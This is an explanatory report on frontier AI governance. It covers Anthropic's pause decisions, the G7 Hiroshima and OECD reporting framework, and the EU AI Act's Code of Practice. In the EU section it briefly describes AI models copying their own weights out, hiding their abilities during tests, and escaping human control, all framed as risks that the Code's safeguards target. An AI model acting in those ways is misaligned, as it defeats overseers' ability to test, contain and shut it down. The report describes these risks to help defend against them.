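Wildeford describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that cuts corners on safety while its rivals take care moves faster, spends less and takes their customers. If its rivals cut corners too, a careful company falls behind. Each company therefore does better by cutting corners whatever its rivals do, even though all of them would be better off if all took care.

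In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all frontier AI development at once. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

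Beyond commercial pressure, Anthropic argues in its policy that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up its promise to pause in anticipation of the problem.

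Some arithmetic shows what this argument depends on. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on a LessWrong post about Anthropic, suggested that a company might see an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops the technology quickly itself and only 60% if someone else does. On those numbers, stopping alone costs 20 percentage points. Now suppose that a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance to 95%, and let p be the probability that one company's halt brings the others along. Halting is then the better choice only if

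0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.80

which means p must be above about 57%. A company that expects its rivals to ignore it will carry on. So will one that overrates its own carefulness, because a larger gap between the 80% and the 60% makes halting look worse. Every developer is likely to believe that it is the responsible one, and Anthropic's reasoning would let each of them continue.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also holds a more hopeful view of competition, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes it as working through recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

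This may well be how safety frameworks spread from one company in 2023 to twelve two years later, although the Seoul deadline also helped. The effect should be strongest for practices that attract staff and customers without slowing anyone down, such as publishing a framework or inviting outside testers. It should be weaker for pausing, because a rival gains most by not pausing. Gallagher concludes that the policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic, and that only rules that applied to every company would have lasted.

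### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purposes were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

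Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

Taken at face value, this counts against the strongest version of the competition argument. A company in a close race accepted a delay that no law or incident had forced on it. According to Dearnaley, OpenAI had slowed down by about as much that autumn, but because of safety problems. Anthropic's investors knew of at least some of the drawbacks of its delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported on 19 November that the company's prospectus disclosed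 such a delay and warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its public offering that day, a record, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

There are two reasons not to draw strong conclusions from the delay. Protecting model weights from thieves also protects the company's most valuable property, so the commercial case for this safety measure is unusually strong. Amodei also presented the delay as a recent decision to hold the next generation of models to a higher standard. A commitment is meant to let outsiders predict what a company will do, and they can infer little from a decision of that kind about what Anthropic will do next time.

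The six-week delay may also matter less than it sounds. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect with its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better methods, which the postponed run can then use.

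On this model, the less conspicuous 14-day wait would do more, because it acts on the research itself. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model and finds that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, and Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Amodei thinks slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not achieve that.

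These figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland calls his estimates for waiting periods highly uncertain. The figures also measure only the length of the delay, so they would not reflect the benefit if Anthropic does secure its weights by January. Lifland considers the announcement a step in the right direction but would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

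One commenter on LessWrong raised the more basic doubt that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably blow the whistle. The Seoul commitments provide no better way to check than relying on a whistleblower.

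## The G7 Hiroshima process and its public reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, tried to give companies a common form for reporting what they had done, which the White House and Seoul commitments had not provided. Its governments wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, to design a questionnaire about it. Organisations answer voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

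### From the Hiroshima summit to the first reports

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023 and issued its code of conduct on 30 October that year, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group. Like the White House, the G7 presented its code as a stopgap. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is meant for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Japan has since passed its own AI statute. Unlike the White House, the G7 also promised to develop tools for monitoring whether organisations followed the code.

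The reporting framework took another 15 months. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD to develop it. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists the 17 organisations in the task force that advised on the design, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The OECD piloted a draft with 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The framework opened on 7 February 2025. The OECD published the first 19 reports that April, announcing them in *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

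Japan recruited governments outside the G7 through its Friends Group, which launched in May 2024 and had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026. Members endorse the principles of the process, but joining does not oblige their companies to report. The OECD's eligibility rules barred organisations in 13 member countries, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, from reporting, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

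### The code's eleven actions

In the code, the G7 calls on organisations to:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using both internal and independent external testing.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish a report on every significant new release, covering its abilities, limitations, suitable uses and test results.
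4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academics.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks, and train staff to follow them.
6. Protect systems, including model weights, against hackers, intruders and insiders.
7. Use watermarks or similar techniques, where feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content.
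8. Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Most of this resembles the White House commitments of three months earlier, which also list self-replication among the risks to test for. The main additions are the governance policies and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

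The code has no equivalent of the thresholds that companies agreed to set in Seoul. The G7 tells organisations not to develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but leaves them to decide which risks are substantial. Most of the other wording leaves them as much discretion, with frequent use of "should", "as appropriate" and "are encouraged to".

### The questionnaire

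The first version had 39 questions in seven areas. The wording survives in a sample report by the OECD (2025) for an imaginary "ExampleCompany".

| Area | Questions | What the OECD asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation classifies risks, how it tests a system before moving it beyond development, and whether it uses outside experts |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How test results lead to action, and how the organisation handles bias, copyright, privacy and the security of model weights |
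| Transparency reporting | 5 | What it publishes about its systems' abilities, limitations, test results and training data |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Where risk management sits in the organisation, how it trains staff, and how it records and shares incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | How users can tell that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output |
| Research and investment | 4 | What it spends effort on in safety, fairness, provenance, and social or environmental risk |
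| Human and global interests | 4 | Which socially useful projects and digital literacy programmes it supports |

Under information security, the OECD asked how organisations limit access to unreleased model weights and whether they have a programme for detecting insider threats. Most of the White House signatories had published little or nothing on these subjects. Participants have to answer every question, which makes it harder to avoid a topic, although several answered "not applicable".

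Other questions can be answered without revealing much. Asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks, ExampleCompany answered only "Yes". Another question combines risk metrics, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, and rewards for people who report them, so a company can focus on whichever it handles best. No question covers how many incidents there were, or whether a test result ever led the organisation to hold back a release.

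The reporting framework sets no compute threshold or other test of capability for participants. The OECD defined advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, which is so broad that nearly any user of modern AI could take part. The first 19 organizations to report included Google, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

### How far two reports can be compared

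Anthropic and Microsoft answered the same 39 questions in April 2025. Anthropic's report is 10 pages long and Microsoft's is 60, according to the table of submissions in Bogen and colleagues' appendix. ExampleCompany's report is 12 pages long and has a short paragraph of placeholder Latin under most questions.

About a third of the 24 organisations that had reported by November 2025 relied heavily on links to other documents. Large firms with plenty of published material did so most, so a company with a short report may still disclose a lot elsewhere. Some organisations used links to add detail, but others used them in place of an answer. Replacing answers with links defeats much of the purpose of a common questionnaire, because readers have to assemble the answer from pages that the company can later change.

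A long report may not be informative either. TELUS Digital, a Canadian digital services company, submitted 43 pages, more than anyone except Microsoft, but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, used its nine pages to outline how it advises clients. Both organisations appear to have answered in good faith, but neither report is much help in understanding how a developer controls the risks of its own model.

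The privacy question should be a better test, since every organisation has to protect somebody's personal data. The OECD asked how organisations protect privacy and stop their systems from divulging confidential information. Bogen and colleagues found that companies tended to say they had privacy policies and practices but give little detail about them, such as how they obscure personal information in training data or prevent a model from revealing what people have typed into it. Such answers are easy to compare, but the comparison shows only that the companies have policies.

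The organisations' answers also differed in scope and perspective. Thirteen of the 24 described company-wide practices, ten combined these with material on particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). The rest took some other approach.

### What the first 20 organisations reported

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, published by the OECD in September 2025, analyses the first 20 submissions. The findings describe what organisations reported, and the summaries mostly use "many" or "several" instead of counts.

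Organisations assessed risk by combining numerical measures with expert judgement. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early summary based on 19 reports, larger companies tended to concentrate on systemic risks such as societal bias and large-scale misuse, while smaller ones tended to concentrate on the risks of their own sector. Organisations developing highly capable models had capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, as expected after the Seoul commitments.

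Many organisations reported red-teaming, and several used AI tools to test other AI systems. All described several layers of protection, such as filtering training data, fine-tuning the model and checking its outputs. Some released systems in stages. A few were looking into security problems that artificial general intelligence might bring, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

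Companies' transparency depended on who their customers were. Companies that sell to the public often publish model cards or system cards, which describe what a model can do and how it performed in tests. Those that sell to other businesses tend to give this information privately, in contracts, which may serve their clients well but means outsiders can't check it. Companies were inconsistent in what they disclosed about training data, particularly those supplying other businesses.

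For content authentication, most organisations used disclaimers or interface design to tell users that they were dealing with AI. Only a few large technology companies had gone much further, with watermarks or cryptographic signatures. This seems to conflict with the study of the White House commitments, in which watermarking was the best-kept promise. The results probably differ because the White House signatories were mostly large technology companies, whereas the OECD's group included telecoms operators, consultancies and a school.

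Companies' practices may also have varied less than their reports did. Hersey (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributed part of the wide variation to the unstructured form. A company that left staged release out of its report may have practised it without thinking to mention it. Hersey also noted that organisations emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If it did influence them, some of the conduct described under this voluntary scheme was preparation for binding law.

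### The Brookings assessment

Bogen and colleagues wanted to learn more about organisations that had not taken part. They read the 24 reports, interviewed people involved with the framework and surveyed 110 people in the AI community, of whom researchers were the largest group. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results don't represent the industry. About half of respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Brookings disclosed that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all file reports, are among its donors, and that one of the ten authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time of publication.

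According to the assessment, filling in the form helped participants clarify who was responsible for what, find gaps, and bring scattered policies together. It might lead organisations with immature processes to improve them, and it gave those with good processes a reason to get their departments to talk to each other. A report could also help business customers choose a supplier, or reassure the public and potential recruits.

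Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force had filed a report. Meta and Mistral AI helped to shape the questions but did not answer them. Smaller firms often lacked the staff or the policy knowledge to take part, and some specialised companies thought the framework was meant for developers of large models. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a company with better practices than its rivals gains little by reporting them if readers can't tell a good report from a mediocre one.

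Their main recommendations follow from this. They would:

- mix structured questions with open ones and add some quantitative measures;
- give developers, deployers and advisers different guidance, with examples of a good answer;
- get companies to answer in the form itself, to separate what they already do from what they plan, and to identify which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined;
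- have governments and large customers take reports into account when they buy AI or fund it.

The last of these would probably change participation most, because it would give companies a financial reason to report. It would also increase what a company could gain by exaggerating in an unchecked report, which is a good reason to introduce audits first.

The OECD found that participants strongly objected to any ranking, one obvious way of making the reports more useful. They argued that it would penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. Their concern about honesty is reasonable, at least while nobody verifies the answers, because a company that admits to a weakness would score below one that conceals it. But companies with weak practices also have a self-interested reason to oppose ranking. In any case, outsiders can rank whatever participants publish, as SaferAI did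 with the safety frameworks.

### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role. It adds questions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Several questions combine tick-boxes with free text, as Bogen and colleagues had suggested. The OECD says the framework is open to organisations "across the AI value chain", and it particularly wants more small and medium-sized firms to take part.

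The tick-boxes have already made the results easier to use. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. One of the eight, a firm with fewer than ten employees, considers for each AI tool "what it could do without human action". The first round of reports produced few such figures.

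By the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list had 60 reports, 25 from the first version and 35 from the second. Sixteen of the 25 early reporters had filed again, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and, apparently, Google. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, had each gone more than a year without filing another report.

Nineteen organisations reported for the first time, ten of them French. No French organisation had reported in the first round, when Japan, which started the process, supplied the most reports. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so recruitment seems to depend a good deal on which government is asking organisations to take part. The newcomers include the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelance marketplace Malt. Cohere is the only newcomer that had signed the Seoul commitments.

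More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to complete a report. Six months later, only about 20 had done so, a poor completion rate for a pledge that requires only a questionnaire. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not yet filed. They still have time, because the OECD accepts reports at any time and has moved the cutoff for its next analysis, originally 1 September 2026. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* gives the new cutoff as 15 January 2027.

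### Evidence about disclosure and evidence about conduct

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

The framework's only penalty is removal from the web page that lists participants. The OECD may remove an organisation that has not reported for over a year, has given inaccurate information, or has acted inconsistently with its report. OECD staff do not investigate, so someone else would have to discover the inaccuracy. A company that gives a false answer might also be liable under consumer law, as with other misleading public statements.

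The framework has had some effect on disclosure. Forty-four organisations have published at least one report in one place and under the same headings, and many of the smaller ones would probably never have published anything similar without it. The gain is smaller for frontier developers. Only six of the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments have filed (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), and they already published safety frameworks. Meta, xAI and NVIDIA have filed nothing.

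The reports are much weaker evidence of what organisations actually do. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly distinguish practices already in place from planned ones. Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores, so readers usually can't tell whether the red-teaming found anything.

Even if a company accurately reports good practices, its report does not show that the framework led to them. In June 2026 the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the framework with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice. It found that 80% of the questions covered matters also addressed by the EU rules, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, aligned strongly or partially with the rules, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. A company that signed the Code of Practice can reuse much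 of the same evidence in its report. This reduces the work of reporting, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the company adopted a practice because of the voluntary framework or because of the EU rules.

The best evidence that reporting changes anything inside an organisation comes from the participants, several of whom told the OECD that the exercise had unexpectedly clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This is quite believable, because nobody can answer questions on insider threats, copyright, watermarking and board oversight without consulting several departments, and the benefit is modest enough that a company has little reason to invent it. But these organisations had chosen to take part, and better communication does not show that their models became safer. In their survey, Bogen and colleagues asked a more useful question,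 whether completing the form had helped change an organisation's policies, but their report gives no tally of the answers.

Supporters also expect organisations to learn from each other's reports. Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, argues that companies need a common language because national rules are diverging (OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*). Salesforce helped to develop version 2.0, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, the figures on agents suggest how this could work. A firm that has assessed only the model behind its agents can now see that eight others also assess the tools their agents can reach, and can read how they do it. Most of the first-round reports did not contain enough of this detail for organisations to learn from one another.

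In a June 2025 statement, CAIDP, a member of the process's community of partner organisations, welcomed the first reports as a meaningful step. It also urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law, because voluntary commitments would not give people's rights enough legal protection.

Sixteen organisations have answered twice, but the OECD changed the questions between 2025 and 2026, so a difference in an organisation's answers may only reflect a new question. A cleaner comparison will be possible only if the same organisations complete version 2.0 a second time.

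## The EU's duties for general-purpose AI and the Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union has required much of what organisations report voluntarily to the OECD. The AI Act's basic tier of duties covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and its upper tier adds risk management for models with systemic risk. The Act states these duties in a few sentences, and the much longer Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil them.

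### What every provider must do

A provider is a company or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. Providers can be based anywhere, but those outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The upper tier begins at 100 times that compute.

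The current law, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives these providers four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation of the model, covering how they trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
2. Give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its abilities and limitations and to comply with the Act themselves.
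3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the opt-outs of rightsholders who do not want their work mined for data.
4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Of the four requirements, only the training summary has to be public. The documentation goes to authorities and business customers, so under the basic tier the public learns something about a model's data but very little about its safety.

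The duties apply only if a provider places a model on the market, which the Commission interprets broadly. This includes offering the model for download, through a programming interface, or inside a chatbot or mobile app. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a developer keeps only for its own research seems to fall outside this definition, even though it could be stolen or behave dangerously inside the company. The Code narrows this gap a little by requiring signatories to account in their safety frameworks for models they are still developing or use only internally.

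Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold for the upper tier. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this test. Someone who removes an open model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning therefore does not take on a provider's duties, and the original developer has to anticipate such tampering.

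### What the upper tier adds, and how a model enters it

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a reproduction of the statute. They must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
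- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack.

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold has them. The European Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission says a model below the threshold might still pose systemic risk because of its reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks).

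The two-week limit for notifying the Commission starts when the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it may start before the model exists. Developers allocate computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total at that point. They must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain their method.

A provider that disputes the presumption can do so in the same notification, under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The provider bears the burden of proving that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. Its upper-tier duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have already made the model safe. If only a filter stops a model from helping to make a weapon, the model still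 poses the risk, and the filter counts as part of the provider's mitigation.

If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the upper-tier duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission designated a model for its equivalent capabilities or impact, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal.

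The rebuttal procedure may become more important as the industry grows. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to rise as the most advanced models improve. It also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a new model only slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP should have a better case for exemption each year. This makes the fixed threshold less rigid, but each provider still has to make its case individually, and the Commission has to review it. The Commission also has the power to raise the threshold itself, but the July 2026 text on its *Article 51* page still has 10²⁵.

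### Open-source models and models already on the market

Providers of open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation, supply information to business customers or appoint an EU representative. They still have to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

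The European Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. The provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, and anyone must be free to use, change and redistribute the model. A licence limited to research does not qualify, nor does one that requires a further licence once a product has more than a set number of users. The provider also may not make money from access, which the Commission says includes advertising on the only website that hosts the model and collecting users' personal data for anything but security. However, a licence may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

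Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" material if this is impossible or would be disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify any gaps this leaves.

The scope of this extension depends on what counts as the same model. In the Commission's view, a large pre-training run and everything the provider later builds on it are one model. A version released in 2026 could therefore still benefit from the extension if the provider built it on a model that was on the market before August 2025. Because a growing share of improvement comes from post-training, the two-year extension may cover some fairly new capabilities.

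### How the Code came about

Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the AI Office, led the drafting of the Code from July 2024. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states contributed through three rounds of consultation, 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions. Article 56 of the Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the experts published the Code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Without an adequate code by August, the Commission could have imposed common rules on all providers.

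The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter, Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, is built around a form designed to help providers record the information that Article 53 requires. Signatories agree to fill in the form and keep it up to date, to give the relevant parts to those entitled to them, and to protect the quality and security of the records. In the copyright chapter, they commit to drawing up, updating and implementing a copyright policy.

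The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Commission says a handful of companies develop. The chapter sets out ten commitments in 40 pages (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*).

### The safety and security chapter, step by step

A signatory first writes a safety framework. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The framework sets out how the company will assess and limit systemic risks, when it will run tests during development, and when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company must review the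 framework at least every 12 months after the model goes on the market, and the review must cover any times the company did not follow it.

The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. Samwald and colleagues specify four that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
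- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

The company then analyses each harm, combining test results with other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how likely and how severe it is. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The requirements for testing are stricter. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and must minimise the chance that the model hides its abilities during the test. They also need enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

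The company compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached. The company also adds a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment and, if necessary, hold back or withdraw the model in the meantime.

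The Code leaves the choice of safeguards mostly to the company. Samwald and colleagues list examples such as filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. The safeguards must be robust enough to withstand attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning. This requirement is hard to meet for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because anyone can fine-tune the model and the developer cannot withdraw it.

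Security is much more specific. At a minimum, the company has to protect its weights against insiders and against a defined outside attacker: a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks. Samwald and colleagues do not name state attackers in this minimum, though companies must also include any others they expect. The listed measures include:

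- a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
- strong encryption in storage and transport;
- a check at least every six months of who and what has access to the weights;
- background checks on staff;
- isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

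Before the model goes on the market, the company writes a model report for the AI Office. The report includes the test results, the safeguards, the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. The company generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

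The eighth commitment requires the company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that management, and checking that these arrangements are adequate. One way to comply is to put support and monitoring under an executive who does not also run research or product development. The commitment also covers staff, money and computing power for these roles, and a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture is that the company does not retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

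Where the Act says "without undue delay" about serious incidents, the Code has deadlines.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

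The reporting period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and its final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. A near miss does not require an incident report, but it can oblige the company to revise its model report. The AI Office may therefore still learn of it, but much later.

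Under the last commitment, the company keeps detailed documentation for at least ten years after release. It publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

### What the Code took from companies and what it added

Much of this would have been familiar to companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, because the chapter and their own frameworks share a central idea, which is to set capability thresholds in advance and attach safeguards to them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the draft Code's safety measures in detail with what leading companies already did or had promised to do.

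The Code nevertheless commits every signatory with a model in the upper tier to practices that some companies had already adopted. By METR's count, for example, xAI's framework lacked both full elicitation and a promise to halt development, but xAI has agreed to both by signing the safety chapter.

Although Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, as a signatory of the Code it has still agreed to go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The Code makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But Anthropic writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so how much the commitment restricts it depends on how strict those criteria are and how willing the AI Office is to challenge them.

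In other places the Code went well beyond what companies had offered the public. Under the Code, companies give a regulator unredacted model reports, with raw samples, on a fixed schedule, which their own frameworks did not provide for. Companies can now also give an authority details of their model-weight security in confidence, which removes the main excuse for not disclosing them under the White House commitments.

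The most contested addition is external evaluation. In addition to its own tests, a signatory must, with two exceptions, have qualified outsiders test the model for each systemic risk before release. These evaluators must be financially independent of the company and outside its control, and the company must give them adequate access, time and information.

The first covers a model that is about as safe as one the company already understands well, or safer. The new model must score no higher than the older one on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and must not create any materially different route to harm. This seems sensible for a small variant of an existing product, and it should not help a company whose new model is clearly more capable. One weakness is that the older model can predate the Code, and perhaps no outsider ever tested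 it.

The second exception applies if the company looks early for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. A public call open for 20 business days can count as a sufficient search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, because the company decides what access and terms it offers, and few evaluators will accept poor ones. The company has to justify using the exception in its model report, which gives the AI Office a chance to object. The European Commission has said that, for now, it will take into account that the market for external evaluators is still developing.

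After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

### What a signature is worth in law

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act impose obligations on providers whether or not they sign the Code. According to the European Commission, the Code adds no obligations of its own. A signatory that ignores the Code therefore faces legal consequences only if it has also failed to comply with the Act.

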